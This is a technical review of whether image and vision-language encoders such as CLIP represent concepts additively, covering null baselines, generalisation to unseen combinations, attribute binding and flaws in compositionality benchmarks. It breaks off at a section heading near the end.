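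Guo and colleagues found something similar in BERT. Before training, their predictions had a cosine of 0.9884 with the true averages, and 0.9882 after shuffling. They conclude that the untrained embeddings do not capture relationships between concepts. But the right combination was among the five nearest 44 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance. The embeddings all point in almost the same direction, so the cosine barely distinguishes them, but the ranking still detects small differences. Shared words probably explain these differences.

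The shuffled baseline also changes how to interpret their results on training. The cosine rose from 0.879 after 20,000 steps to 0.954 after two million, which Guo and colleagues describe as a steady increase in compositionality. But the shuffled cosine rose from 0.772 to 0.909, so the gap between the two shrank from 0.107 to 0.044. The share of combinations found among the five nearest stayed between 44 and 55 percent, with no clear trend.

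*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations of the embeddings among its possible null models. A rotation can test whether individual coordinates have a special meaning, but it is no use as a control for a compositionality test that uses only sums, distances and cosines. It leaves every length and angle unchanged, so the rotated model will get the same score as the original.

### Measuring the interaction

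The size of the interaction is the most direct evidence about additive structure, but some of it always comes from sampling noise. Suppose each combination has m images, and let s² be the average squared distance between an image's embedding and the average embedding for its combination. Even if the true vectors add exactly, the squared lengths of the measured interactions in a 3 × 3 grid will sum to about 4s²/m, because the main effects leave four degrees of freedom and noise contributes about s²/m to each.

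This comes to 0.14s² with about 29 photographs per combination, as in the bird subset, and 0.036s² with about 111, as in the CLEVR subset. Exact addition is consistent with an interaction near this level but not with one far above it. With enough images, even a tiny interaction will be detectable, so a useful report would give the interaction's share of the variance as well as a significance test.

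The additive share is much more informative on large grids. In a 3 × 3 grid, a share of 60 percent is close to the 50 percent that the null model's random combinations would give. On MIT-States, the null model's share is only 1.3 percent. Trager and colleagues report an average squared distance of 0.78 between two captions there, which is about twice the variance and so implies a variance of about 0.39. Their captions are on average 0.23 from the additive approximation, so the additive part would explain about 41 percent of the variance. For UT Zappos, the same calculation gives about 45 percent, compared with 14 percent for the null model.

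These estimates are uncertain because the published distances may not be exactly comparable. For the untrained encoder on UT Zappos, the published averages imply a residual larger than the total variance, which is impossible for a best-fitting approximation. Still, 41 percent is so far above 1.3 percent that random combinations don't plausibly explain the result for CLIP's captions, even though more than half of the variance comes from interaction.

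## Do image models recognize combinations they were not fitted on?

Most of the tests so far fit something to every combination of concepts and then measure how good the fit is. A harder test leaves one combination out of the fitting and tests on it. For example, a researcher can train a color probe on the embeddings of red cubes, blue cubes and blue spheres, then apply it to red spheres. The probe will be right only if red changes the embedding of a sphere in much the same way as it changes that of a cube.

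If a model gives every combination its own random vector, the probe will do no better than guessing, because the vectors for red spheres have nothing in common with those for red cubes. The test also detects the large interaction in the earlier three-coordinate model, which got a perfect score on Stein and colleagues' test. That model put red spheres at (1, 1, 10), red cubes at (1, −1, −10), blue spheres at (−1, 1, −10) and blue cubes at (−1, −1, 10).

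Suppose a researcher fits a color classifier and a shape classifier to the last three, placing each boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The classifiers label the red sphere a blue cube, because only blue cubes had a third coordinate of 10 in the training data. If the third coordinate is removed, they label it correctly.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the vectors add exactly, because a small interaction would move the red sphere's vector slightly but leave it on the right side of both boundaries.

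### New to the probe or new to the encoder

The probe and the encoder (the network that computes the embeddings) have separate training sets. A researcher can keep red spheres out of the probe's training set, but CLIP may have trained on thousands of them. If the probe succeeds on red spheres, the encoder's vector for red works for spheres as well as cubes. The encoder may have learned this from pictures of red spheres, so the result doesn't show that it can handle combinations it never trained on.

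Researchers usually can't check what an encoder was trained on. OpenAI, for example, did not release CLIP's training set. LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, is public, and *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) shows which adjectives and nouns occur together in its captions. Most pairs never do, and plausible ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" are rare or missing. But captions can omit details, so a photo of a tiny seat may be captioned only "seat".

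Another approach is to use images so odd that they are unlikely to be in any training set. Uselis and colleagues use PUG-Animal, the part of PUG that shows animals with textures such as grass or asphalt in places such as a boxing ring or the ocean floor. They say this dataset came out after the CLIP models, which is true of the original CLIP, from 2021, but not of SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2, two similar models in their study that appeared in 2025, about two years after PUG.

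The only way to be sure is to train the encoder from scratch.

### More images or more combinations?

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, by the same three researchers as the 2026 paper, did this with ResNet-50, a standard image network. Each experiment used two attributes, such as color and shape, with the same number of concepts. The network learned to predict both attributes from images of only some of the combinations. The images came from dSprites, Shapes3D, PUG, FSprites (a new set of hard-to-distinguish shapes), and a set of colored handwritten digits.

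With three concepts per attribute and each concept in two training combinations, accuracy was close to 100 percent on the training combinations but much lower on the other three. For handwritten digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78 percent. Each dataset also had at least one attribute for which accuracy fell much less, by between 3 percent (orientation in FSprites) and 17 percent (object color in Shapes3D). These figures are probably optimistic, because the team chose the best version of each network by its accuracy on the test combinations.

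Training on four times as many images of the same combinations, up to 120,000 on two of the datasets, still left accuracy on new combinations 60 to 80 percent lower.

In that experiment, however, each concept appeared in only one training combination. If every red object is a cube and every cube is red, the data don't determine whether the label "red" refers to the color or the shape, and adding more red cubes wouldn't change that. So the experiment shows that more images can't replace missing combinations, but it doesn't show whether more images help once each color appears with several shapes.

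Adding combinations did help. Accuracy on unseen combinations rose when the team kept the number of concepts fixed and trained on more of their combinations. It also rose when they added concepts and kept the size of the dataset fixed. (In this second experiment, only one combination per concept was missing, so the share of combinations in training also increased, from 67 percent with three concepts to 90 percent with ten.)

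The paper describes three phases as the share of combinations in training increases:

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of a probe trained on all combinations | Network's accuracy on unseen combinations | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | About chance | Little additive structure |
| 25–75% | 100% | 60–80% | Partly additive |
| Above 75% | No further change | Above 90% on most datasets | R² above 0.8 |

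R² is the share of the embeddings' variance that sums of concept vectors explain. In the last phase, the cosine similarity between vectors from different attributes was below 0.1.

In the middle phase, a probe trained on every combination could decode both concepts perfectly. But the network still misclassified many of the combinations it hadn't trained on, because the position of the concept information in the embedding space depended too much on the combination.

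### Why two combinations per concept can be enough

The same paper proves that, with additive embeddings, a classifier can learn from very few combinations. Suppose the training set contains red cubes, red spheres, blue spheres, blue cylinders, green cylinders and green cubes. Each color and each shape appears in two combinations, and three combinations are missing. If the embeddings are additive, the missing ones follow from the others:

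red cylinder = red sphere − blue sphere + blue cylinder

The same reasoning applies to blue cubes and green spheres. For two attributes with n concepts each, the paper proves that training on two combinations per concept is enough for a linear classifier to classify every unseen combination correctly. With 100 colors and 100 shapes, it can learn to recognize all 10,000 combinations from 200.

The proof assumes that the concept vectors span 2n − 1 dimensions, the most that additive structure allows. This assumption fails if, for example, the vectors for different sizes lie along a line, and such lines are common in trained models. Uselis and colleagues found that one dimension captured at least 95 percent of the variation among the vectors for the six sizes in dSprites.

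The combinations must also be linked by shared concepts. Suppose red and blue appear only with cubes and spheres, while green and yellow appear only with cones and cylinders. Each concept can still appear in two combinations, but there is no way to tell whether the difference between the two groups comes from their colors or their shapes.

### Pretrained models with few combinations

The paper then tested four pretrained encoders: CLIP, DINOv2, and two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet labels and one with the first DINO method, which, like DINOv2, learns from images without labels or captions. The team estimated concept vectors from two combinations per concept and used them to classify the remaining combinations.

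No encoder was perfect, but all four exceeded 90 percent accuracy at naming the background in PUG. On every dataset, the best encoder exceeded 90 percent for at least one attribute. CLIP did best on color, and DINOv2 on attributes such as shape, size and orientation. A model can therefore have reusable vectors for some attributes but not others, and an average over attributes would hide that difference.

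The team also trained probes on the frozen embeddings, choosing the best of a linear probe and two small neural networks. These did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but all of them improved with more training combinations. If the embeddings had been exactly additive and had met the condition on dimensions, two well-chosen combinations per concept would have been enough.

### Three demands on a model

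Additive structure makes it possible to recognize new combinations, but is it necessary? Uselis and colleagues prove that it is, if a model has to meet three demands:

- **Divisibility:** the classifiers must leave room in the embedding space for every combination.
- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations must be right about all the others.
- **Stability:** classifiers trained on different permitted sets must give every input the same probabilities.

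Divisibility alone limits how few dimensions an embedding can have. Three yes-or-no attributes have eight combinations, but three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions aren't enough. In general, an embedding needs at least one dimension per attribute, however many concepts each attribute has.

The main proof is for attributes with two concepts each and covers two kinds of permitted training set. The first is any set of just over half the combinations. The second is a single starting combination plus every combination that differs from it in one concept. With two colors and two shapes, both kinds consist of any three of the four combinations.

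In that case, the argument runs as follows:

1. If a linear classifier can separate the training examples, gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss moves toward the one with the widest margin. Scale this classifier so that the closest examples score +1 on one side and −1 on the other.
2. By stability, every training set gives the same color classifier. Each combination is the only example of its color in one of the training sets, so it must be one of the closest examples there. Every red combination therefore scores exactly +1 for color and every blue one −1, whatever its shape. The same is true of shape, with spheres at +1 and cubes at −1.
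3. The widest-margin classifier's weight vector runs along the shortest line between the two classes. If the training set is red cube, blue cube and blue sphere, this line runs from red cube to some point p between blue cube and blue sphere. If it is blue cube, red cube and red sphere, the line runs from blue cube to some point q between red cube and red sphere. Both training sets give the same classifier, so red cube − p = q − blue cube.
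4. Both cubes have a shape score of −1, and p and q score at least −1. The left side of the equation therefore has a shape score of zero or less, and the right side zero or more. Both must be zero, which means that p is blue cube and q is red cube.
5. The step from blue cube to red cube therefore depends only on the color classifier. The same argument gives the same step from blue sphere to red sphere, so the embeddings are additive.
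6. Changing the shape doesn't change the color score, so the step from cube to sphere is perpendicular to the color classifier's weight vector. That vector points along the step from blue to red, so the color and shape steps are perpendicular.

This argument requires stability. Without it, an embedding can move within the region for its combination and still be classified correctly. Uselis and colleagues constructed examples in which linear classifiers are right about every combination but R² is as low as 0.32.

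### Why the vectors have to be perpendicular

The theorem is also about how the classifier learns, so it doesn't contradict the earlier example of a grid that is exactly additive even though color and shape aren't perpendicular. In that grid, red is (1, 0) and sphere is (0.6, 0.8), with blue and cube as their negatives.

Suppose the training set contains a blue cube at (−1.6, −0.8), a red cube at (0.4, −0.8) and a red sphere at (1.6, 0.8). The shortest line between the two colors runs from the blue cube to the red cube. The widest-margin classifier puts its boundary halfway along that line, so it labels everything with a first coordinate above −0.6 as red. This includes the blue sphere, which was left out of training and is at (−0.4, 0.8).

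The vector (1, −0.75), which picks up color but not shape, would classify all four combinations correctly. A researcher could find it by working out the concept vectors first, but ordinary training on these three combinations doesn't produce it. Uselis and colleagues explain in an appendix that additive structure is enough to construct a good classifier, while perpendicular vectors ensure that ordinary training produces it. They also prove the converse of their theorem for attributes with two concepts. If the embeddings are additive and the color and shape steps are perpendicular, ordinary training meets all three demands.

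The theorem assumes linear classifiers, training that continues to its limit, and a fixed encoder. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that in practice an encoder is trained once on one dataset. The theorem also requires the classifiers to be right about every combination and to agree exactly. No pretrained encoder in these studies meets these requirements, and the theorem doesn't establish how close to additive an encoder must be if it is right 90 percent of the time.

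### How additive are CLIP, SigLIP and DINO?

Uselis and colleagues measured additive structure in about 30 versions of CLIP, SigLIP (a similar model with a different training loss) and DINO. They used three datasets with every combination of their concepts:

| Dataset | Attributes | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| PUG-Animal | 4 | 39,168 |
| dSprites | 6 | 180,000 |
| MPI3D | 7 | 64,800 |

For each encoder, they computed R² in three steps:

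1. Train a linear probe for each concept and keep only the part of each embedding that lies in the space spanned by the probes' weight vectors. This removes information about things that the dataset doesn't label.
2. Whiten the result, which means rescaling it so that every direction has the same variance. Otherwise a few large directions could dominate the score.
3. Compute the concept vectors from averages in the usual way, add up the vectors for each image's concepts, and compare the sum with the image's embedding.

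If z is an image's embedding after centering and the first two steps, and û is the sum of its concept vectors, then

R² = 1 − Σ‖z − û‖² / Σ‖z‖²

where both sums run over all images. A score of 1 means exact addition.

Uselis and colleagues illustrate why whitening is needed with a two-dimensional toy example that contains no information about the second attribute. R² is 0.991 before whitening, because the first attribute accounts for nearly all the variance, and drops to 0.564 afterwards.

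The trained encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6, while a random baseline scored between 0.12 and 0.42. The baseline is presumably the untrained encoder that the paper uses elsewhere. The ranges overlap, but every trained encoder beat the baseline when both were tested on the same dataset. Uselis and colleagues conclude that the embeddings are only partly additive.

The baseline is important here because the first step keeps the directions that best follow the labels, which should raise R² for any encoder. Before that step, sums of concept vectors would explain less than 1 percent of the variance on grids this large if every combination had its own random vector.

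The toy example also shows why a score of about 0.5 is hard to interpret. It could mean that every attribute is roughly half additive, or that some attributes are almost perfectly additive and the encoder barely represents the others.

Uselis and colleagues also find that the remainder, the part the sums leave out, is spread over many directions, which they take as a sign that it has no particular structure. But whitening makes this spread almost inevitable, because it gives every direction a variance of 1, so no direction can contribute more than 1 to the remainder. If the remainder is half of the total variance, it must occupy at least half of the directions.

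### Are their vectors perpendicular?

Uselis and colleagues compared the angles between concept vectors using the absolute value of the cosine. In the trained encoders, the average was 0.09 to 0.12 for concepts from different attributes and 0.53 to 0.55 for concepts from the same attribute. An untrained encoder had the same pattern, but its average for concepts from different attributes was higher, at 0.32.

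The pattern is therefore weak evidence about training, but training does seem to bring vectors from different attributes closer to a right angle. This may be because the trained encoders learned to separate the attributes, or because an untrained encoder's embeddings vary along only a few directions, which leaves less room for vectors to be perpendicular.

Random directions in a 768-dimensional space, a typical size for these encoders, have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. The trained encoders' vectors are therefore less perpendicular than random ones would be, and their remaining overlap needs explaining.

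### Accuracy on unseen combinations

Uselis and colleagues then tested whether more additive encoders recognize new combinations more accurately. They trained a linear probe for each attribute on 10 percent of the combinations and measured its accuracy on another 10 percent. On all three datasets, encoders with a higher R² also had higher probe accuracy. The untrained encoder had a low R² and low accuracy. The relationship held when the share of combinations used for training ranged from 0.1 to 99.9 percent, though it flattened where accuracy was close to its maximum.

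"Unseen" has a weaker meaning here than in the experiments that trained networks from scratch. In dSprites, a combination specifies color, shape, size, orientation and two coordinates for position. Each pair of color and shape appears in 6,000 combinations, and the probes train on about 600 of them. A red heart in the test set may be at a new position, but the color probe has already trained on hundreds of red hearts.

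PUG-Animal is a harder test because each animal appears against each background in only nine versions. If the probes train on a random 10 percent of the combinations, about 43 percent of the test images show an animal and a background that never appeared together in training. An even harder test would hold out entire pairs, such as every image of a red heart.

### Does additive structure explain the accuracy?

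The correlation could have another cause. A better encoder may represent size, texture and background more clearly, which would raise R² and also improve its probes' accuracy on any images, including those with familiar combinations. For example, if an encoder contains no usable information about size, its size probes will be inaccurate and will point in more or less arbitrary directions. The space in which R² is measured includes those directions, which lowers the score. A correlation would therefore appear even if additive structure had no effect on accuracy.

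The untrained encoder doesn't rule this out. It has the same architecture as a trained one, so the size of its embeddings can't explain its low scores, but it is also a bad encoder overall. A better comparison would use encoders that are equally accurate on familiar combinations and check whether the more additive encoders are more accurate on new combinations.

The networks trained from scratch come closer to this comparison. A probe trained on every combination had already reached 100 percent by the second phase, so the concepts were no easier to read in the third. R² and accuracy on unseen combinations still rose together between those phases. But the share of combinations included in training also rose, which could have caused each increase separately.

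The theory gives a reason to expect additive structure to help, because perfectly additive embeddings with perpendicular steps guarantee success in the two-concept case. But the correlation does not show how much of the difference between, say, CLIP and DINO comes from additive structure and how much comes from one encoder being better overall.

Uselis and colleagues also found the correlation without training any probes, by using embeddings of prompts such as "A picture of a small object" as classifiers. They did this for PUG-Animal and for ImageNet-AO, whose image captions each pair an adjective with a noun. From ImageNet-AO they kept the 80 most common adjectives and the 80 most common nouns, which left 3,243 images for 6,400 possible pairs.

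Averages would have been unreliable with so many empty cells, so they estimated all the concept vectors together by solving a system of linear equations. Encoders with a higher R² were again more accurate. This makes it less likely that the result depends on how the probes were trained, but a better encoder could still score higher on both R² and accuracy.

### Is a three always a three?

The same concept can also look very different across kinds of images, as with three dots, three raised fingers and a handwritten 3. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tests whether 46 image encoders represent the change from two to three in the same way for dots, fingers, handwritten digits and rendered spheres.

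For each kind of image, they paired pictures of two with pictures of three, choosing the pairs that minimized the total distance between embeddings. They averaged the differences between paired embeddings to get the direction from two to three. They then computed the cosine between this direction and each pair's difference, either for the same kind of image or for another kind, and compared it with the cosine for random pairs of images.

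Within one kind of image, the direction beat the random baseline in every encoder. This test is easy to pass, because the average difference within the pairs equals the average embedding of the threes minus the average embedding of the twos, however the pictures are paired. If those two averages differ clearly, the test will almost always succeed.

Transfer to another type of image, which is a real test, succeeded in only 46.9 percent of cases. An encoder trained on image labels failed to transfer for 8 of the 12 ordered pairs of image types, while CLIP transferred for all 12.

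Success here means only that the cosine was higher than chance. For CLIP, the cosines were 0.08 to 0.29 across kinds of image, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within one kind. For SigLIP, they were higher across kinds, at 0.17 to 0.54. The 0.54 came from applying the direction found with dots to spheres. Dividing it by 0.77, the value for spheres alone, roughly corrects for the variation between individual pictures. This gives a cosine of about 0.7 between the two directions, or an angle of about 45°. The same calculation for applying the dot direction to handwritten digits gives about 75°.

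Dots and spheres may match better partly because going from two to three adds a round object to the picture in both cases, while going from a handwritten 2 to a handwritten 3 does not. An encoder could represent this shared visual change without having a general concept of three.

### Photographs

Sonthalia and colleagues also tested concepts in photographs, including seven pairs of opposites from MIT-States. The results varied widely:

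| Change | Transfers that beat chance |
|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 94.6% |
| Ancient to modern | 81.7% |
| Clean to dirty | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 18.3% |

The dog and horse test compared image styles, such as photos and sketches, and the age test compared faces with hands. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that transfer is easier when the visual evidence stays the same, as with an animal's shape or wrinkled skin. A dirty carpet and a dirty swimming pool look much less alike. Sample size may also have affected the results, because the MIT-States tests used only 30 images for each condition and could have missed a weak shared direction.

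Encoders with more consistent directions within each kind of image also tended to have more transferable ones. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) ranged from 0.38 to 0.89 across the ten changes tested. Sonthalia and colleagues say they are not claiming a causal effect, and the encoders' overall quality could again explain both.

They also used the directions as classifiers. For example, they took the direction from two to three in pictures of dots and used it to separate twos from threes in pictures of fingers. Encoders whose directions matched better across kinds of image were more accurate (τ = 0.77 for numbers and 0.66 for clean and dirty). They used five labeled examples of each class from the new images to set the boundary.

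These results extend the evidence to ordinary photographs, but they test a weaker property than additive structure. The change from clean to dirty must point in the same direction each time, but it can be any length. The results are also not an independent replication, because Uselis and Oh coauthored all three papers.

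## Which combinations cannot be represented by adding concepts?

An image with two objects raises a question that an image with one object can't: which color goes with which shape? Researchers call this the binding problem. Suppose a model represents a scene by adding up the vectors for all the concepts in it. Two different scenes then get these sums:

- red cube and blue sphere: R(red) + R(cube) + R(blue) + R(sphere)
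- blue cube and red sphere: R(blue) + R(cube) + R(red) + R(sphere)

The order of addition doesn't matter, so the two scenes have the same vector, and no probe can use it to tell them apart. With three objects that all differ in color and shape, six pairings have the same sum. With five, 120 do.

Building a vector for each object first, then adding the objects, doesn't necessarily help. The difference between the two scenes is then

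u(red cube) + u(blue sphere) − u(blue cube) − u(red sphere).

The interaction measures departure from a parallelogram and is zero whenever color and shape combine additively. So a model that adds its objects together can bind color to shape only through the interaction, which tests of additive structure count as error. The earlier three-coordinate model, which has a large interaction, puts the first scene at (0, 0, −20) and the second at (0, 0, 20). Without the third coordinate, both scenes are at (0, 0).

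Datasets with one object per image don't test whether a model binds attributes to objects. A model could score perfectly on the single-object CLEVR images that Stein and colleagues used whether or not it does this.

### Ways to keep the pairs apart

One remedy is to give every pair its own vector, but the number of vectors then grows as fast as the number of composites. If the model learns each vector separately, it has no vector for a pair that was missing from its training data.

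Another option is to transform each object's vectors according to its role, as Andreas did, and then add them. With matrices A and B for the first and second objects, the two scenes become A(red + cube) + B(blue + sphere) and A(blue + cube) + B(red + sphere), which generally differ. But this requires a rule for which object comes first, and reversing the order changes the vector even though the scene is the same.

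Multiplication avoids the need for an order. Let red and sphere be +1, and blue and cube be −1. The product of color and shape is −1 for a red cube and for a blue sphere, so a scene containing both totals −2. The product is +1 for a blue cube and for a red sphere, so a scene containing those totals +2. The third coordinate in the earlier model is ten times this product. A model that has learned to multiply color by shape can also apply this rule to a new pair.

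A model can also output a list of vectors, with a separate slot for each object. Color and shape can be perfectly additive within a slot. But comparing an image with a caption then requires working out which slots correspond, whereas CLIP compares one vector with another.

According to *Where Compositionality Hides* (Anudeep and Poddar, 2026), Kang, Song and colleagues prove in *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) that embeddings made by adding up the parts of objects can't solve binding. Kang and colleagues propose a remedy, similar to slots, that compares captions with each patch of the image.

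### Early evidence that CLIP doesn't bind

In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, first posted in 2022, Lewis, Nayak and colleagues found that CLIP could combine a color and a shape for single objects but did much worse when a scene required binding. In 2023, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues argued that CLIP and similar models often behave like "bags of words", meaning that their behavior depends on which words or concepts are present but not on how they are arranged. Their benchmark, ARO, compares an image's true caption with versions whose words have been reordered.

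Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) give the usual explanation in *No Hard Negatives Required*. CLIP learns by picking the right caption for an image out of a batch. Captions are long and detailed, so a list of the concepts in the image is nearly always enough to find the right one. Learning binding would therefore do little to improve the model's performance in training.

Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, extended the benchmark by Lewis and colleagues. (Lewis is a coauthor of both papers.) They rendered CLEVR-style scenes with eight colors and four shapes, and had models choose a label such as "yellow cube" that correctly describes one object. These are the results for CLIP without further training, on two test sets:

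| Task | Labels to choose from | Chance | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 32 | 3% | 81% and 87% |
| Two objects, unrelated wrong labels | 3 | 33% | 85% and 70% |
| Two objects, two of the wrong labels swapped | 5 | 20% | 22% and 34% |

For an image of a yellow cube and a cyan cone, the swapped labels are "yellow cone" and "cyan cube". A model that scores labels by adding a color score to a shape score should get about 25 percent on this task, which is close to CLIP's results. "Yellow cube" scores higher than "cyan cube" only if yellow scores higher than cyan, and higher than "yellow cone" only if cube scores higher than cone. If each comparison independently has a 50 percent chance of favoring the right label, both do so 25 percent of the time.

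Fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy to 75 percent on combinations of color and shape from its training set, but only 23 percent on new ones. ViLT, which processes the image and the text together in one network, reached nearly 100 percent on familiar combinations and 83 percent on new ones. This suggests that CLIP's difficulty has much to do with comparing separate vectors for the image and the text. But ViLT stayed close to chance on "left" and "right", even after fine-tuning.

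### Binding within images and within text

A model can fail to match images with captions even if each embedding contains the pairings of attributes with objects. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested the matching and the embeddings separately in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. CLIP had to choose between the right caption and one with the colors swapped, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. CLIP was right 56 percent of the time on CLEVR and 50 percent on PUG:SPARE, a set of photorealistic scenes with textured animals.

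They then trained a linear probe for each kind of object. The cube probe, for example, takes an embedding of a two-object scene and predicts the cube's color from eight options. On CLEVR, these probes were 96 percent accurate on image embeddings and 100 percent accurate on text embeddings. On PUG:SPARE, they were 95 and 100 percent accurate.

The paper compares these results with a chance level of 12 percent, which is too low. A bag of concepts still reveals which two colors are present, and guessing between them gives about 50 percent. The paper also includes a better control, which uses encoders trained to recognize colors and objects without linking them. Probes on those encoders reached 66 percent for images and 85 percent for text. The image result is therefore strong evidence of binding, but the text result is weaker evidence because an encoder with no training in binding already keeps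 most of the pairings.

The probe results are also weak evidence about new pairs of an attribute and an object. Koishigarina and colleagues write that each such pair appears in only one of the training, validation and test sets. They presumably mean the combination of both objects in a scene, since a probe can't learn to answer "red" for cubes if none of its training cubes are red.

### Sums of whole objects

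In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) explain how a linear probe can succeed. They estimated a vector for each kind of object by averaging the embeddings of all two-object scenes that contain it, then tried to reconstruct each scene's embedding by adding two object vectors. When they averaged separately for each object position, the sums explained 92 percent of the variance in CLIP's caption embeddings, 84 percent for PUG:SPARE images and 83 percent for CLEVR images. For an encoder with random weights, the same method explained only 69 percent for captions and 53 percent for PUG:SPARE images.

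So CLIP represents a scene roughly as the sum of its objects, but it does not represent each object as a simple sum of concepts, because the probes would then have failed. Uselis and colleagues report that a small neural network could not learn the mapping from concepts to object vectors. They conclude that CLIP has in effect memorized each combination, which corresponds to the remedy of giving each pair its own vector.

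That would explain why matching fails. A probe on images only needs the two scenes' image embeddings to differ enough to detect, and a probe on text only needs the same of their caption embeddings. Matching needs the image difference and the caption difference to point in similar directions. If they are perpendicular, the gap between the two captions' scores is the same for both images, so CLIP picks the same caption for both and gets 50 percent accuracy. Two encoders that each memorize object vectors in their own way are unlikely to agree on pairs that were rare in training.

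On this account, the problem is fixable. Koishigarina and colleagues improved matching on several benchmarks by applying one linear transformation, trained on captions with swapped attributes, to the text embeddings. Uselis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch and found that these models bound new pairs when the training data included enough combinations. The models' object vectors depended on products of concepts, as in the multiplication example. Uselis and colleagues therefore reject the view, which they attribute to Kang and colleagues, that recognizing concepts and binding them fundamentally conflict. The two positions are partly compatible, because a proof about sums of parts doesn't apply to a model that multiplies the parts before adding the objects.

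A probe tested on photographs did worse. Anudeep and Poddar trained a small neural network on pairs of CLIP image and caption embeddings to detect mismatches. On captions with swapped objects or attributes, it scored between 50.0 and 51.5 percent, no better than guessing. They conclude that the embeddings don't separate swapped captions under this probe. But this probe had a much harder task than Koishigarina and colleagues' probes, because it had to learn how images correspond to text, for an open-ended range of objects, from a few hundred examples. Its failure therefore doesn't show that the embeddings lack the information needed to detect the swaps.

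### How Winoground decides who is right

Benchmarks for matching get their ground truth from someone writing or generating a wrong caption that closely resembles the right one. Winoground, which Thrush, Jiang and colleagues published in 2022, has 400 items, each with two images and two captions. The two captions use the same words in a different order, such as "people fall on the leaves" and "the leaves fall on people", and each fits one of the images.

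A model passes an item's Text test if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other caption. It passes the Image test if each caption scores higher with its own image than with the other image. The Group test requires both. Random scores would pass the Group test one time in six, since the two correct pairs must have the two highest of the four scores.

| Model | Text | Image | Group | Correct pairing has the higher total |
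|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 25% | 25% | 16.7% | 50% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 31.0% | 11.3% | 9.0% | 64.5% |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 37.3% | 16.5% | 12.3% | 70.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.8% | 42.5% | 30.0% | not reported |

These figures come from Anudeep and Poddar. CLIP and SigLIP do worse than random on Image and Group because one image often scores higher than the other with both captions, perhaps because it shows the shared content more clearly. To remove this effect, they took out the part of each image embedding that points along the average of the two caption embeddings. They prove that this never changes which caption scores highest for an image, and that it makes the Group score equal to the Text score. CLIP's Group score rose from 9 to 31 percent.

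The last column avoids the problem in another way, by comparing the total score of the two correct image-caption pairs with the total for the two swapped pairs. The correct total is higher exactly when the difference between the image embeddings and the difference between the caption embeddings have a positive dot product, so the comparison measures the agreement that binding requires. CLIP does only slightly better than chance on it.

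The same correction raised SigLIP-SO400M's Group score from 37 to 67 percent on ColorSwap, a benchmark with swapped colors. Winoground is a less pure test of binding because some of its items require counting, and Diwan, Berry and colleagues argued in 2022 that many depend on common sense and world knowledge.

### Getting the answer from the caption alone

Most other benchmarks show a model one image with a right and a wrong caption. If the wrong captions differ in style from the right ones, a program can pick the right one without using the image. In 2023, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues found such differences in ARO, whose wrong captions come from simple rules that often produce nonsense. They built SugarCrepe to fix this, using a language model to write more fluent wrong captions. Each wrong caption replaces something in the right caption, swaps two things in it, or adds something that isn't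 in the image.

The "add" items are flawed because adding something to a caption makes it longer. Anudeep and Poddar found that always choosing the shorter caption gets about 99 percent of these items right. The same rule gets 51 to 55 percent right on the other items, where the captions are usually the same length.

SugarCrepe++, a successor to SugarCrepe, gives each image two correct captions with different wording, and a model must score both higher than the wrong caption. With random scores, this would happen a third of the time. The table combines the length rule with results from Pham and colleagues, whose own method is C²LIP.

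| Method | Add | Replace | Swap | Swap, SugarCrepe++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Shorter caption, no image | 99% | 51–55% | 51–52% | not reported |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 73.0% | 80.0% | 62.7% | 45.7% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 89.0% | 86.0% | 71.9% | 57.9% |
| NegCLIP | 85.8% | 85.0% | 75.3% | 53.4% |
| CE-CLIP | 92.9% | 87.0% | 74.9% | 34.3% |
| C²LIP | 94.2% | 88.3% | 73.1% | 55.2% |
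| CLIPS ViT-L/14 | 86.6% | 86.1% | 77.8% | 59.4% |

On the "add" items, all of these models do worse than the rule that ignores the image, so an average over all of SugarCrepe is hard to interpret. The "swap" items come closest to testing binding. The length rule does not help on them, but other cues may remain. Pearson and colleagues note that the correct captions in SugarCrepe are still more likely to occur in training data. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues reported in 2025 that simple rules that ignore the image rival CLIP on most benchmarks of this kind.

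Testing against a single wrong caption can be misleading, as CE-CLIP shows. CE-CLIP, which was trained on artificial wrong captions, beats CLIP by 12 points on SugarCrepe's swaps. But when two correct captions must both score higher than the wrong one, it falls to about chance, well below CLIP. It may have learned to recognize the style of artificial captions, or to penalize any rewording.

SugarCrepe++ also has a test without images, in which the two correct captions must be closer to each other than to the wrong one. CLIP passes 27 percent of the swap items, less than the 33 percent expected from random scores. This is presumably because a swapped caption shares more words with the original than a paraphrase does. Probes can recover pairings from CLIP's text embeddings, but distances between those embeddings seem to depend mainly on which words the captions contain.

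C²LIP is an attempt to fix the training by matching images with short phrases such as "a red couch" as well as full captions, because many images contain a couch and something red. During training, it also extracts the parts of the image relevant to each phrase before the model merges everything into one vector. Pham and colleagues say this merging causes a "complete loss" of the links between attributes and nouns. The probes on CLIP's merged embeddings suggest this claim is too strong, though the links may well become harder to use.

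### How much of the failure is binding?

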